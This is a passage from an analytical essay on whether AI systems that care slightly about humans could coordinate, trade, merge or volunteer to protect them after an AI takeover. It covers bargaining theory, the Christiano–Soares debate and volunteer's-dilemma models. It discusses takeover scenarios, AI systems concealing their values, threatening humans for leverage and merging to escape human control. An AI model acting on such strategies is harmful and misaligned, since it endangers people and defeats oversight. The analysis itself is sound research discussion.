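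Fast negotiation wouldn't prevent free riding, because a system that can join a coalition in a nanosecond can decline just as quickly. In Krier's example, a factory pays residents for accepting its emissions, so a resident who stays away might miss the payment. The AI systems lack that reason to join, because a coalition for humans would collect contributions instead of handing out money.

Easier communication also creates new problems. Shahidi and colleagues note that when AI makes job applications almost effortless to write, employers can receive so many that they struggle to pick the right candidate. Proposals for joint projects could pile up in the same way. One party can also pose as many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. For example, a list of 25 willing contributors would be unreliable if one system had supplied 20 of the names. Shahidi and colleagues discuss possible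 remedies, such as verified identities and fees for posting, but they write about agents that serve human customers in digital markets and explicitly exclude superintelligence. Their chapter supports the claim that routine deals will become easier to arrange, but offers much less evidence about bargains between the most powerful systems in the world.

Medema describes research on "voluntary transaction costs", which parties create to block a bargain that would harm them or to free ride on one that would help them. An AI system could free ride on others' contributions to human safety by making itself hard to reach or its interests hard to establish, however easy communication became.

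### Private information and commitment

Even perfectly rational parties can miss a deal that would help them all. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* draws on research on the causes of war to explain two reasons: private information and the difficulty of making binding promises.

If two states agreed on each side's chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed resources accordingly and avoid fighting. But each may know things about its own strength that it can't safely reveal. The United States, for example, might struggle to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike without helping an enemy find them. Among the hundred systems, the most important private information is each system's stake. A system that seems not to care about humans is unlikely to be pressed to contribute, so each has a reason to understate its concern.

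Medema calls private information and the strategic behaviour it allows "deadly for the Coase theorem". He cites a result by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that bargaining between rational parties with private information about an indivisible good has no fully efficient equilibrium. Some bargains succeed despite private information, and well-designed procedures can get parties to report honestly, but those procedures usually need a central organizer. Medema also notes that free communication might make agreement less likely, because parties can use it to make threats as easily as offers. Forethought has a related worry that a group able to act together on a shared good is also easier to threaten with something it dislikes. An AI system that cared nothing for humans could threaten them to extract payment from systems that did care.

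Assadi mentions several technologies that might reduce the information problem. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A system might use one to show that it owns enough computing power to contribute its share without revealing where that power is. Proving what it values would be much harder. Assadi argues that if future AI systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be little more transparent to them than our brains are to us. A cryptographic proof can establish that a file contains certain numbers, but other systems would still have to work out what those numbers show about the system's concern for humans.

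The commitment problem remains even when everyone has the same information. Suppose two countries agree that the first would win a war 60 percent of the time, so they divide the disputed resources 60-40 in its favor. Those resources make the first country stronger, and it may later try to take the rest. A coalition for humans would face this problem for as long as humans needed protection, and a member that had grown stronger might stop contributing.

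One remedy is escrow, where each party hands over a deposit that it loses if it breaks the deal. Researchers have proposed this for environmental treaties, and Assadi thinks it could work for other agreements too. If every paying system deposited two units against a share of 0.98, a system that defaulted would lose more than it saved. Someone would still have to hold the deposits and decide when a member has defaulted. The parties could also build "treaty bots" together, machines designed only to enforce the agreement, but each party would have to trust that the others hadn't tampered with them during the design.

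The Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, shows how hard that could be. Entrants write code that looks harmless to expert readers but secretly misbehaves. The 2015 scenario was a nuclear disarmament treaty in which a program had to confirm whether an object was a real warhead without revealing the measurements. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it compared, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Assadi reports an objection that a programming language designed for proving programs correct might have stopped this trick, but parties could still misinterpret what jointly written software does.

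Assadi concludes that nobody should be very confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception. Some optimism is still reasonable, since AI systems could put a lot of effort into making themselves trustworthy when being trusted benefits them. But Assadi's conclusion doesn't support the stronger view, held by some futurists, that advanced AI systems would coordinate almost perfectly.

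### Merging instead of trading

Companies that can't agree on a contract sometimes merge. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) suggested that AI systems might find this much more attractive than companies do. Trading partners have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what they don't know about each other. A merger avoids some of these problems, but a merged company has to get its managers to serve its owners. Two AI systems could instead create a third that pursues a combination of their goals. They might build it in a place that both can inspect, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut themselves down.

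Systems that each care only slightly about humans could protect them by merging. If all hundred systems merged and the new system gave their goals equal weight, it would compare a combined value of 400 with a cost of 98 and protect humans without negotiating with anybody. A merger of only 25 would be enough. The other 75 would still benefit without contributing, but they would miss the merger's other benefits, such as security from one another. Systems might therefore merge for reasons unrelated to humans and protect humans as a result.

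This assumes that the systems have goals they can write down and add together, and that those that care about humans can join the merger. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considered systems that let humans shut them down or change how they work. Such a system apparently could not merge with one that refuses human control, because the merged system can't both accept and refuse it. If mergers bring a competitive advantage, the systems that defer most to humans may lose influence over what happens to humans.

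### A body with power to tax

The hundred systems could also give up some independence to a common authority that collects 0.98 units from each. Each system would gain 3.02 units, and none could free ride. Forethought prefers taxation to voluntary contracts. It favours spreading power among many people, to get the benefits of larger numbers, under one government or a few that can make people contribute. On this view, millions of independent states would be a poor arrangement because nothing could compel any of them to contribute.

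AI systems would first have to create such an authority. Each system would prefer to be exempt from the tax. If the tax needs everybody's consent, a single system can hold out. If it doesn't, somebody must be able to impose it on those who refuse. Assadi writes that a world government might arise through voluntary transfer of power or through conquest, and expects a mixture of both in practice. He finds it much easier to imagine nearly every country joining voluntarily than all of them. Existing international bodies mostly lack force and rely on incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building weapons in violation of the non-proliferation treaty.

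A taxing authority could also abuse its power. Krier discusses this problem as the "political Coase theorem", a term he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Rulers can't make a binding promise not to exploit their power, because nobody above them can enforce it. For AI systems that care only slightly about humans, even a small risk of abuse would outweigh the benefit of the tax. Suppose that each of the hundred systems owns 1,000 units and that a tax protecting humans is worth 3.02 units to each. A 0.31 percent chance that the authority would later seize everything is an expected loss of 3.1 units, so no system would accept the tax for the sake of humans alone.

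Taxation becomes more plausible if the authority already exists for other reasons, such as preventing war. Enough members must then want to spend taxes on humans. If 60 of the hundred systems care about humans, they can vote to protect humans and make the other 40 pay for something those 40 don't value. If only 40 care, their combined stakes of 160 still exceed the cost, but the other 60 can vote the tax down. Forethought sees this as a weakness of government funding and would prefer a method that let any group fund what its members value without charging anybody else.

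### A clause in an agreement they need anyway

Adding humans as a topic in talks about trade and security would save organizing costs, but a system could still decline to take part in that item. If the agreement itself included a clause on humans, a system would have to contribute on their behalf to get the benefits of trade and security. The farm organizations Olson described funded their lobbying in a similar way, through members who wanted cheap insurance.

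Suppose membership of a trade and security pact is worth 10 units to each of the hundred systems, and the pact requires each member to contribute 0.98 units to protecting humans. A system that refuses saves 0.98 but loses 10, so even a system that doesn't care about humans at all would join.

People already have similar agreements that they police themselves. Assadi describes a fishing community in Alanya, Turkey, that was at risk of overfishing in the 1970s. The fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along every day. The fishers enforced the system themselves by monitoring one another. A fisher who finds a rival in his spot has a private reason to object, and objecting helps preserve the fish for everyone. A clause on humans would likewise be more likely to hold if breaking it also harmed some member's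 own interests.

In an essay that Dai's later post quotes, the economist Robin Hanson compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need neighbours who respect property, whether or not those neighbours love them. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably for a long time if robots kept the peace with us through the same laws they used among themselves. On this view, humans might be safe even if AI systems had no concern for them, because a system that broke those laws to take human property would weaken the rules that protected every other system's property.

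Dai replied that AI systems able to merge would have no reason to keep laws among themselves, let alone the same laws. AI systems that coordinate easily enough to make a coalition look achievable could therefore also discard the institutions that humans were relying on. Hanson's idea works best if the systems coordinate well enough to maintain a legal system but not so well that they can replace it.

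Without merging, the members could still leave humans out. They need not write one law for everybody, and human legal systems have often denied rights to whole groups while protecting contracts among those with power. A separate clause on humans also needs a credible penalty. If each pair of members gains from trade, the others may lose more than 0.98 by expelling a member for failing to contribute that amount. They might prefer to overlook the breach, and a system that expected this would stop contributing. The threat is most credible when the other members would lose little from the expulsion or when they fear that tolerating one breach will lead to many more.

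### Treating one's own choice as evidence

The last route relies on the systems reasoning alike, and needs no contract, authority or even contact between them. If the hundred systems are exact copies facing the same decision, whatever reasoning leads one to contribute will lead the others to contribute too. A system that takes this into account compares gaining 3.02 if everyone contributes with gaining nothing if nobody does, so it contributes.

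This reasoning uses evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about how the world will turn out. Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, extends the theory to agents who can never meet. If the universe is vast, it may contain huge numbers of civilizations too distant to affect one another, including some with members who reason much as we do. An agent that funds something these similar reasoners all value gets evidence that many of them are funding it too. Forethought considers this a potentially powerful way to fund shared goods. An agent can't expect to free ride on others whose choices match its own, and even a dictator with no local rivals has a reason to contribute.

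Systems can have reason to contribute even if they aren't exact copies of one another. Suppose that protection comes in degrees, so that each unit contributed is worth 4/98 of a unit to each of the hundred systems, and that one system's decision to give raises the probability that each of the other 99 gives by r. Giving one unit then brings an expected benefit of 4/98 × (1 + 99r), which exceeds the unit given up only if r is above about 24 percentage points. With enough correlated agents, a very weak connection would be sufficient. In Forethought's example with a million people, r needs to be only about a tenth of a percentage point.

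Forethought adds that private spending can also be evidence. If I spend a dollar on my own project, other agents who share that project may do the same. The comparison therefore depends on the ratio of correlated agents who share my broader values to those who share my private ones. If a million agents share my broader values and a thousand share my private ones, a dollar spent on the shared good is evidence of a thousand times as much matching spending as a dollar spent on my own project. Forethought's authors disagree about how large this ratio is, because agents who make decisions in the same way may also tend to want the same things.

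An agent that follows causal decision theory would reject the argument because it considers only what its own action causes. It would reason that its choice doesn't affect what the other systems do, so keeping 0.98 units leaves it better off by that amount unless its contribution happens to be pivotal. Philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, and nobody knows which, if either, powerful AI systems would follow.

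Even among agents that accept evidential reasoning, the correlation between their choices could be too weak. Systems trained in different ways might reach the same decision for unrelated reasons, so one system's choice would be little evidence of another's. Systems descended from the same model might be strongly correlated, which would help here even though their nearly equal stakes make ordinary organizing harder. But a system's choice is evidence about the others' choices only while those are unknown. If a system can read another's code and see that it will contribute anyway, its own choice provides no further evidence about that system. Transparency that would make contracts easier to enforce could therefore weaken this route to agreement.

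The distant version of the argument has another problem for humans, because an AI system in another galaxy may value happiness, knowledge or beauty without caring whether our species in particular survives. Forethought expects this kind of cooperation to favour goods that appeal to many kinds of minds. Humans would benefit if one of those goods were the safety of the species that created each civilization's AI systems. They might lose out if the shared aim were to create as much happiness as possible, since other minds might produce more of it from the same resources.

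## Whether one caring AI would be enough

The hundred systems need a coalition only because protection takes 98 units and no system's stake exceeds 4. Some people think protection would really take a far smaller share of what a powerful AI system owns. If a trillionth of one system's resources could keep humans alive, that system could do it alone, and it would not matter whether the others organized.

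### A trillionth for kindness

Christiano argued for this view on the online forum LessWrong, in an exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano defines "kindness" as caring about whatever weaker agents exist and about what they want. He measures it as the fraction of its resources that a mind would spend on them. In his view, a mind with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to kindness would spare humans, because it would gain so little by killing them.

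Christiano estimated that gain in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He wrote that an AI system that killed humans would have perhaps a billionth to a trillionth more resources. The largest part of the gain comes from speed. Building industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by something like a month. That is about one part in 120 billion if the system expected to use its resources for ten billion years. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks people would willingly spend more than that on treating fictional characters well.

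His evidence that AI systems would have this much kindness comes mostly from humans, the only intelligent species we can observe. He estimates that humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker agents. He also expects trained systems to have messy preferences, and a mind with a trillion small, loosely related preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and act kindly, which seems at least as likely to produce kindness as whatever made humans kind.

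Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. He thinks war between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A system that moves a few days faster than its rivals may capture a much larger share of resources, even though the extra speed adds almost nothing to their combined total. Relatively weak AI systems might also kill people to win control, and some systems might have goals that human survival gets in the way of. Christiano also lists the danger that AI systems care a bit about humans but fail to coordinate. Another commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover by AI with the wrong goals would kill more than 99 percent of people, and later lowered this to about 20 percent.

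Soares adds that an AI might kill humans because they might build a second superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that could threaten the one already in power. A commenter replied that the AI could guard against this by assigning several AI police officers to every human, which would use little energy compared with the humans' own bodies and far less than a trillionth of all resources.

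### Caring in the wrong way

Soares agrees that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But a mind can care about weaker agents in many ways, and he expects most of those ways to leave humans dead or altered beyond recognition.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples of how an AI's care could turn out badly for humans. An AI might grant every wish that fits within some energy budget, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all life forms as equals and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. The supplement adds that a mind's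 preferences affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of parasites that torment their hosts, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise alter them.

A small preference can also go unmet if the AI prefers another use of the same resources. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship, which the fish might not want. On this view, an AI could spend a trillionth of its resources on something close to humans that it likes better.

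Christiano thinks Soares exaggerates how much precision is necessary. He argues that a person who tries to help some creatures and finds that they hate the help will usually try something else, and would certainly notice that the creatures did not want to die. Soares replied that creatures with inconsistent preferences might endorse every step toward a result they would have rejected at the start. He did change his view slightly, giving more weight to the possibility that AI systems keep people alive but warp them.

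Christiano's argument is stronger for bare survival, because leaving people alone takes little understanding of what they want. Soares's worry is more serious if the goal is a good life under AI rule, and it also affects coalitions. Suppose 25 systems each have a stake of 4, but about half want humans to govern themselves and the rest want to remake them as contented pets. Their stakes add up to 100 only if some arrangement satisfies both groups. A system that acts alone has nobody to compromise with, so humans get whatever it prefers.

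### Seventy-seven dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, has argued against a cruder version of the claim, that AI will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so leaving a gap for Earth's light would mean giving up that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault does not send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it. If he funded every goal that cost $77, he would run out of money after about two billion of them.

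Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could buy the sunlight. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently, but this assumes that both will continue to exist. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work did not always pay for their hay. Similarly, an AI might get more from using the sunlight than from anything humans could make with it.

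In a later note, Yudkowsky explained that he meant the analogy narrowly. Arnault could easily buy a $77 cookie, but whether he wants it matters far more than how rich he is. This doesn't contradict Christiano's arithmetic. Yudkowsky describes a mind with no concern for humans, which has no reason to give up even a tiny amount of resources for them, while Christiano describes a mind with a trillionth of its preferences in their favor. For a mind like Christiano's, the amount it would have to give up does matter, and the two disagree about how likely AI developers are to produce one.

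### One star or many

Leaving the gap in the collectors requires 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or about 450 trillionths. If an AI owned the entire output and were willing to give humans only a trillionth of it, that would be far too little for the gap. A billionth would be about twice what the gap requires.

An AI system with 450 stars like the Sun could offset the gap with a trillionth of the energy it collects. If a hundred systems divided up a galaxy of 100 billion such stars, a trillionth of one system's share would be over two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if they had only the Sun to divide, a trillionth of one share would be too small by a factor of 45,000.

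The systems would probably have to decide about Earth early, while they had at most one star between them. Only a patient system could count the stars it expected to reach later among its resources, which would make the gap look small. If a system valued next year's resources 5 percent less than this year's, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by about 0.4 percent, which is four billion times a trillionth. Christiano names such impatience as one reason an AI might not spare humans.

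Keeping people alive does not require sunlight, however. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone. The Sun puts out roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so this is about 1/480 of a trillionth of its output. Even if food, air and shelter raised the requirement a hundredfold, an AI that owned one star could supply it with a trillionth of the star's output. People would live in artificial habitats, and most other species might be lost.

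Recording people's brains and reviving them later, if that is possible, might take even fewer resources. Christiano takes this option seriously for an AI that devotes a trillionth of its resources to humans, but thinks that with a billionth, people wouldn't have to die at all. Soares points out that most people would consider it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and later ran copies of their brains. So whether a trillionth is enough depends partly on what counts as survival.

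### Concern that competition wears away

A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion doubts that slight concern for humans would last long enough to matter. The commenter argues that AI systems will build other AI systems, and that they will differ in how much they care about humans and how good they are at seizing resources. Those best at seizing resources, and at building successors that do the same, will come to own most of them. The commenter expects superintelligent systems to eventually learn to make secure agreements that stop this process, but by then competition might have removed slight concern from all of them.

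How quickly selection would remove a caring AI depends on the share of its resources it spends on humans. If two systems grew at the same rate, except that one spent a trillionth of its resources on humans in each period, that system would take about 700 billion periods to fall to half the size of its rival. Selection this weak could hardly remove anything, which is why Christiano regards the pressure against small amounts of kindness as trivial.

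If industry doubles every month, a system that waits a month to keep Earth livable will be half the size of a rival that didn't wait. Competition could therefore quickly eliminate systems that slow down for humans, but it would do little harm to systems that only spend a tiny part of their income on them. During a race, recording people's brains has an advantage over protecting the planet because it would take a system little time.

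The commenter describes two ways an AI's concern for humans might survive. One system could get so far ahead that it has no serious rivals. Or patient systems could behave exactly like indifferent ones during the race and act on their concern only after reaching an agreement. The patient strategy preserves the concern, but humans also have to survive until the agreement, and systems acting indifferent would not protect them in the meantime.

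### How protection is produced

If some concern does survive, whether one caring system is enough depends on how the systems' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed three cases of this for public goods in 1983. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the defences of a city. If everyone works on a single wall, its strength may depend on their total effort. If the wall varies in height, the city is only as safe as the lowest stretch. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

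The hundred systems could provide three similar kinds of good. A single-provider good exists as soon as one system provides it. A quorum good needs some minimum number of systems, such as the 25 in the earlier example. An every-member good fails if even one system does not contribute.

| Chance that each system does its part | One-payer good | Quorum of 25 | Every-member good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | about 0 | about 0 |
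| 10% | over 99.9% | about 0.001% | about 0 |
| 25% | almost 100% | 54% | about 0 |
| 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 37% |
| 99.99% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99% |

The table gives the chance that humans get the good if the hundred systems act independently. The systems would almost certainly provide a one-payer good even if each were 90 percent likely to ignore humans, but they would usually fail to provide an every-member good even if each were 99 percent reliable.

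### If one payer is enough

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain by providing the good even if it paid the whole cost. Suppose one of the hundred systems has a stake of 103 and the other 99 have stakes of 3 each. The total is still 400, but the first system can pay 98 and come out 5 ahead. It needs no partners, so the attendance costs that kept the identical systems from providing the good do not arise.

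Varian finds that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. An AI that cares a great deal about humans may therefore end up protecting them, even if a less concerned system with factories near Earth could do it with far fewer resources.

Protection is harder to secure when several systems would each be willing to provide it alone. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which a single volunteer can provide a good for everyone. Suppose all hundred systems have a stake of 196, which is twice the cost of protection. Each would rather volunteer than see humans die, but would prefer that another system did so. With exactly one volunteer, no system would gain by changing its choice, but again, identical systems that cannot communicate have no way to settle which one volunteers.

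They might instead choose at random, as in the attendance game. Let c be the cost of volunteering, v each system's stake, N the number of systems and q the chance that any one system abstains. A system that volunteers gets v − c for certain. A system that abstains gets v unless the other N − 1 all abstain, which happens with probability q^(N−1). The two choices are equally good when q^(N−1) equals c/v. The chance that nobody volunteers is then q^N, or (c/v)^(N/(N−1)).

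When c/v is 0.5, humans go unprotected 25 percent of the time with two systems, 42 percent with five, and about 50 percent with a hundred. Adding systems makes each one less likely to volunteer, which more than offsets the larger number of potential volunteers. Diekmann linked this to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied in bystanders to emergencies.

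However, the chance of failure never exceeds c/v, however many systems there are. If the cost were a hundredth of each stake, a hundred systems would fail about 1 percent of the time. The volunteer's dilemma is therefore a serious danger mainly when the cost is close to each caring system's stake. If Christiano is right about how small the cost of protection is, many systems might have stakes thousands of times larger, and more than one would probably volunteer.

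Communication also helps more here than in a coalition that shares the burden. The hundred systems could draw lots, and each would give up 0.98 units on average. The loser would have a reason to follow through even without an enforcer, because it would gain 98 units by protecting humans and nothing if they went unprotected. It could still stall in the hope that another system would step in. Diekmann concluded that the game has a definitive answer about what a rational player should do only when players can communicate freely.

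He also considered "superrationality", in which every player adopts the rule that would be best if all of them adopted it. This resembles the evidential reasoning described earlier. In the hundred-system case, each system would volunteer about 5 percent of the time instead of 0.7 percent, and the chance that nobody volunteered would fall from 50 percent to about 0.5 percent. But this is not an equilibrium, because a system that expected the others to follow the rule would do better to abstain, unless it regarded its own choice as evidence about theirs.

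### The volunteer who can best afford it

In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (1993), Diekmann considers players who differ. He imagines three bystanders, only one of whom can swim, watching somebody drown. Strangely, the random solution makes the swimmer the least likely to jump in. In equilibrium, each bystander's chance of abstaining has to keep the others indifferent between jumping and abstaining, so it depends on the risks the others face. Jumping is very risky for the non-swimmers, so they will do it only if the swimmer is unlikely to.

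Diekmann tested this with 328 students in Mannheim and analysed the answers of the 301 who showed they understood the game. The good was worth 100 points to each player, and each point was worth a tenth of a German mark. The table below covers the two-player games. Its last column shows the chance that neither player volunteers, calculated by multiplying the two abstention rates.

| Cost to the two players | Low-cost player abstains (predicted / observed) | High-cost player abstains (predicted / observed) | Nobody volunteers (predicted / observed) |
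|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50% / 39% | 50% / 39% | 25% / 15% |
| 40 and 50 | 50% / 33% | 40% / 55% | 20% / 18% |
| 20 and 80 | 80% / 16% | 20% / 93% | 16% / 15% |
| 10 and 50 | 50% / 5% | 10% / 81% | 5% / 4% |

The students did the opposite of what the random equilibrium predicts. Those with the lowest cost of volunteering usually volunteered, and their partners relied on them to do so. Diekmann thinks the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a prominent solution explains this better, since a difference in costs makes one player the obvious volunteer. Yet in the unequal games the good would have gone unprovided about as often as the equilibrium predicts.

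The pattern was less clear in groups of five. When one player had a cost of 40 and the other four had a cost of 50, the player with the lower cost abstained 70 percent of the time and the others only 44 percent. The difference in costs may have been too small to single out a volunteer. The students also made their choices without real partners, so the experiment measured what they expected of others rather than how groups actually decide who volunteers.

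The two-player results support the earlier point that large differences between AI systems help settle which one should volunteer. *Let George Do It* repeats Diekmann's prediction that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer, but notes that large groups that have overcome this problem are not hard to find.

Sharing the work can also change the effect of group size. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a task whose cost to each volunteer falls exponentially as more of them take part. In this model, a larger group can be more likely to complete the task if the cost starts low enough.

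### If a quorum is necessary

When no one's stake covers the whole cost, membership becomes a coordination problem, as it did in the attendance game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that members of a subgroup able to fund a good by itself may resent the free riders, but can't punish them by withholding the good without also hurting themselves.

The members may also be unreliable. If each of 25 members has a 95 percent chance of paying, all 25 will pay only 28 percent of the time. Recruiting five spare members raises the chance of getting at least 25 payers to over 99 percent, but it also weakens each member's reason to pay. With 30 members, a given member's payment would decide the outcome only about 1 percent of the time, so a member with a stake of 4 units would gain about 0.04 units on average by paying, while its share of the cost would be more than 3. Spare members therefore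 make the quorum safer for humans only if members have some reason to pay other than the chance of deciding the outcome.

### If every system must refrain

Protecting humans sometimes means not harming them. If each of the hundred systems could release a lethal virus, humans would be safe only if all of them refrained. If each had a 1 percent chance of defecting, the chance of safety would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For the chance of safety to reach 99 percent, each system's chance of defecting would have to be about one in ten thousand.

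These figures assume that the systems decide independently. If the systems were exact copies in the same situation, they would all defect or all refrain, and the chance of safety would be 99 percent. Similarity therefore helps humans when every system must refrain, but it also makes it harder for the systems to choose a volunteer.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about goods that one person's lapse can ruin for everyone, because they leave little room for free riding. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing his duty. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute one after another. They found the least free riding when the smallest contribution set the level of the good, and the most when the largest contribution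 did.

That optimism depends on everyone wanting the good. Varian shows that when safety depends on the least effort anyone makes, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all. Adding parties with varied costs makes the system less reliable, because the lowest ratio among a thousand parties is likely to be lower than the lowest among ten. If 99 AI systems cared about humans and one did not, the 99 would have no reason to continue their costly restraint once they expected the last one to do the damage anyway.

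### Which parts of human survival are one-payer goods

One AI system with enough resources could preserve a record of humanity, store people's brains or keep a sheltered population alive. A second refuge would mainly serve as insurance. Repairing a damaged climate or defending Earth against a strong attacker might require several systems to work together, if the work was too much for any single one. Preventing engineered plagues and keeping the atmosphere free of poison would require every system to refrain from causing these harms.

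Sunlight is a good that takes few resources to provide but still needs everyone's cooperation. The gap in Yudkowsky's example would take very little of the Sun's energy in total, but every system with collectors between Earth and the Sun would have to leave it open. One caring system couldn't open the gap by itself, but it could solve part of the problem alone by supplying the 800 gigawatts and keeping people alive in the dark.

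A caring system might do the same for other every-member goods by building shelters against a poisoned atmosphere or stopping the systems that would poison it. In Varian's model of a defender and an attacker, the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If effort is less burdensome for the defender, relative to what it stands to gain, than for the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. Otherwise, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking.

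An indifferent AI system would gain little from Earth's matter and sunlight, so a system that cared slightly about humans might value Earth more and be able to deter it from taking Earth's resources. Deterrence is less likely to work during a war between AI systems, when a few days' advantage could be worth far more to the attacker than humans are worth to their protector. The protector might then have to offer the other systems something to leave Earth alone, and each system whose restraint was necessary could ask for more than it lost by holding back.

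## Holdouts: refusing to join in order to be paid

A system can demand payment even if it would lose nothing by holding back, as long as the deal needs its consent or restraint and the other parties can't easily do without it.

In land assembly, the standard case, an owner can demand no more than the extra cost to the developer of building without his plot. If the developer could redesign a factory around the plot for 3 units, he would never pay more than 3 for it. *Holdouts and Free Riders* (Cohen 1991) paired holding out with free riding, but a coalition can replace a free rider's contribution with someone else's. It cannot do the same when a system that could release a virus or put solar collectors between Earth and the Sun holds out, because nobody else can refrain on its behalf.

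The refusal also has to be believable. A system with a stake of 4 would lose those 4 units if its refusal prevented the deal, so the others might doubt the refusal and decline to pay. An indifferent system's refusal is easier to believe, because it would lose only the payment it was holding out for.

### Nine indifferent systems

Suppose that, besides the hundred systems, there are nine more that do not care about humans. These nine lose nothing by holding back, and humans are safe only if all nine hold back. The calculations below extend the earlier example and do not come from a published model.

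Protecting humans still creates a surplus of 302 units. If the hundred caring systems bargain as one party, and the ten parties split the surplus equally, the coalition and each holdout get 30.2 units apiece. Each caring system then gets 0.302 instead of 3.02. Humans are just as safe as before, but nine tenths of the surplus goes to systems that do not care about them.

These payments make the coalition harder to organize. The minimum coalition of 25 systems had 2 units to share, but has only 0.2 after an equal split with the holdouts. Each member then gains 0.008 units, so an attendance cost a tenth as large as before is enough to keep a member away.

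Other bargaining assumptions give the holdouts less than the equal split. If the coalition could make a single final offer, they would accept almost nothing. If all 109 systems had an equal claim, each would get 2.77 units, and the holdouts would take 25 in total. That division seems too generous to the caring systems, because the rest could go ahead without any one of them. The holdouts would also get less if they merged, since as a single party they would receive half of the surplus, or 16.8 units each.

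The timing of payments can matter even more. Suppose the coalition pays the nine one at a time and cannot recover what it has paid, as in the land sales that Miceli and Segerson modelled. The last holdout can then bargain for half of the full 302 units, or 151, because the earlier payments are already spent. The one before it can get half of the 151 that would remain, and so on back to the first, which gets about 0.59. Each holdout therefore has a strong reason to stall. The coalition also ends up with about 0.59 units, for all hundred members.

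If holding back cost each of the nine even 1 unit, the coalition could not afford to pay the first of them, although the deal would create 293 units. A contract under which no payment is due until all nine have signed prevents this. The equal split among ten parties assumes such a contract.

### The reward for hiding concern

Suppose now that nobody can tell which systems care, and that humans also need the restraint of the hundred caring systems. One of the hundred passes as indifferent. The other 99 have combined stakes of 396, which leaves a surplus of 298 after the cost of protection. They bargain as one party and split the surplus equally with ten apparent holdouts, including the system that hid its concern, so each of the eleven parties gets about 27.1 units. That system also gains the 4 units that human safety is worth to it, for a total of 31.1. If it had admitted its concern, it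 would have gained 0.302 units.

| Caring systems that hide their concern | Payment to each holdout, real or pretended | Net gain of a system that hides | Net gain of a system that admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.2 | – | 0.302 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 31.1 | 0.274 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 17.1 | 0.146 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 0.034 |
| 75 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.001 |
| 76 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

Systems gain by hiding that they care until only 25 admit it. If one more hides, the deal collapses. This is the minimum coalition again, except that its members now keep almost nothing. The imitators also reduce the real holdouts' payment from 30.2 units to 0.02.

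### Why honesty gets harder in large groups

The table assumes one way of splitting the surplus, so a better procedure might get honest answers. But Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, showed that any such procedure has limits. They considered a yes-or-no decision to which everyone must agree. Each party privately knows what a yes would be worth to it, possibly a negative amount, and one party's value reveals nothing about another's. Under very mild conditions, the probability of an efficient yes falls to zero as the number of parties grows. They also constructed an example in which this happens even though everybody knows that a yes would be efficient.

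Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain the reasoning behind results of this kind. A change usually benefits some people and harms others, so the natural solution is to tax those who gain and compensate those who lose. But then the gainers have a reason to understate their gains, and the losers have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Only the risk of blocking a change they want deters gainers from lying. In a large group, this risk almost disappears because one person's answer hardly affects the decision.

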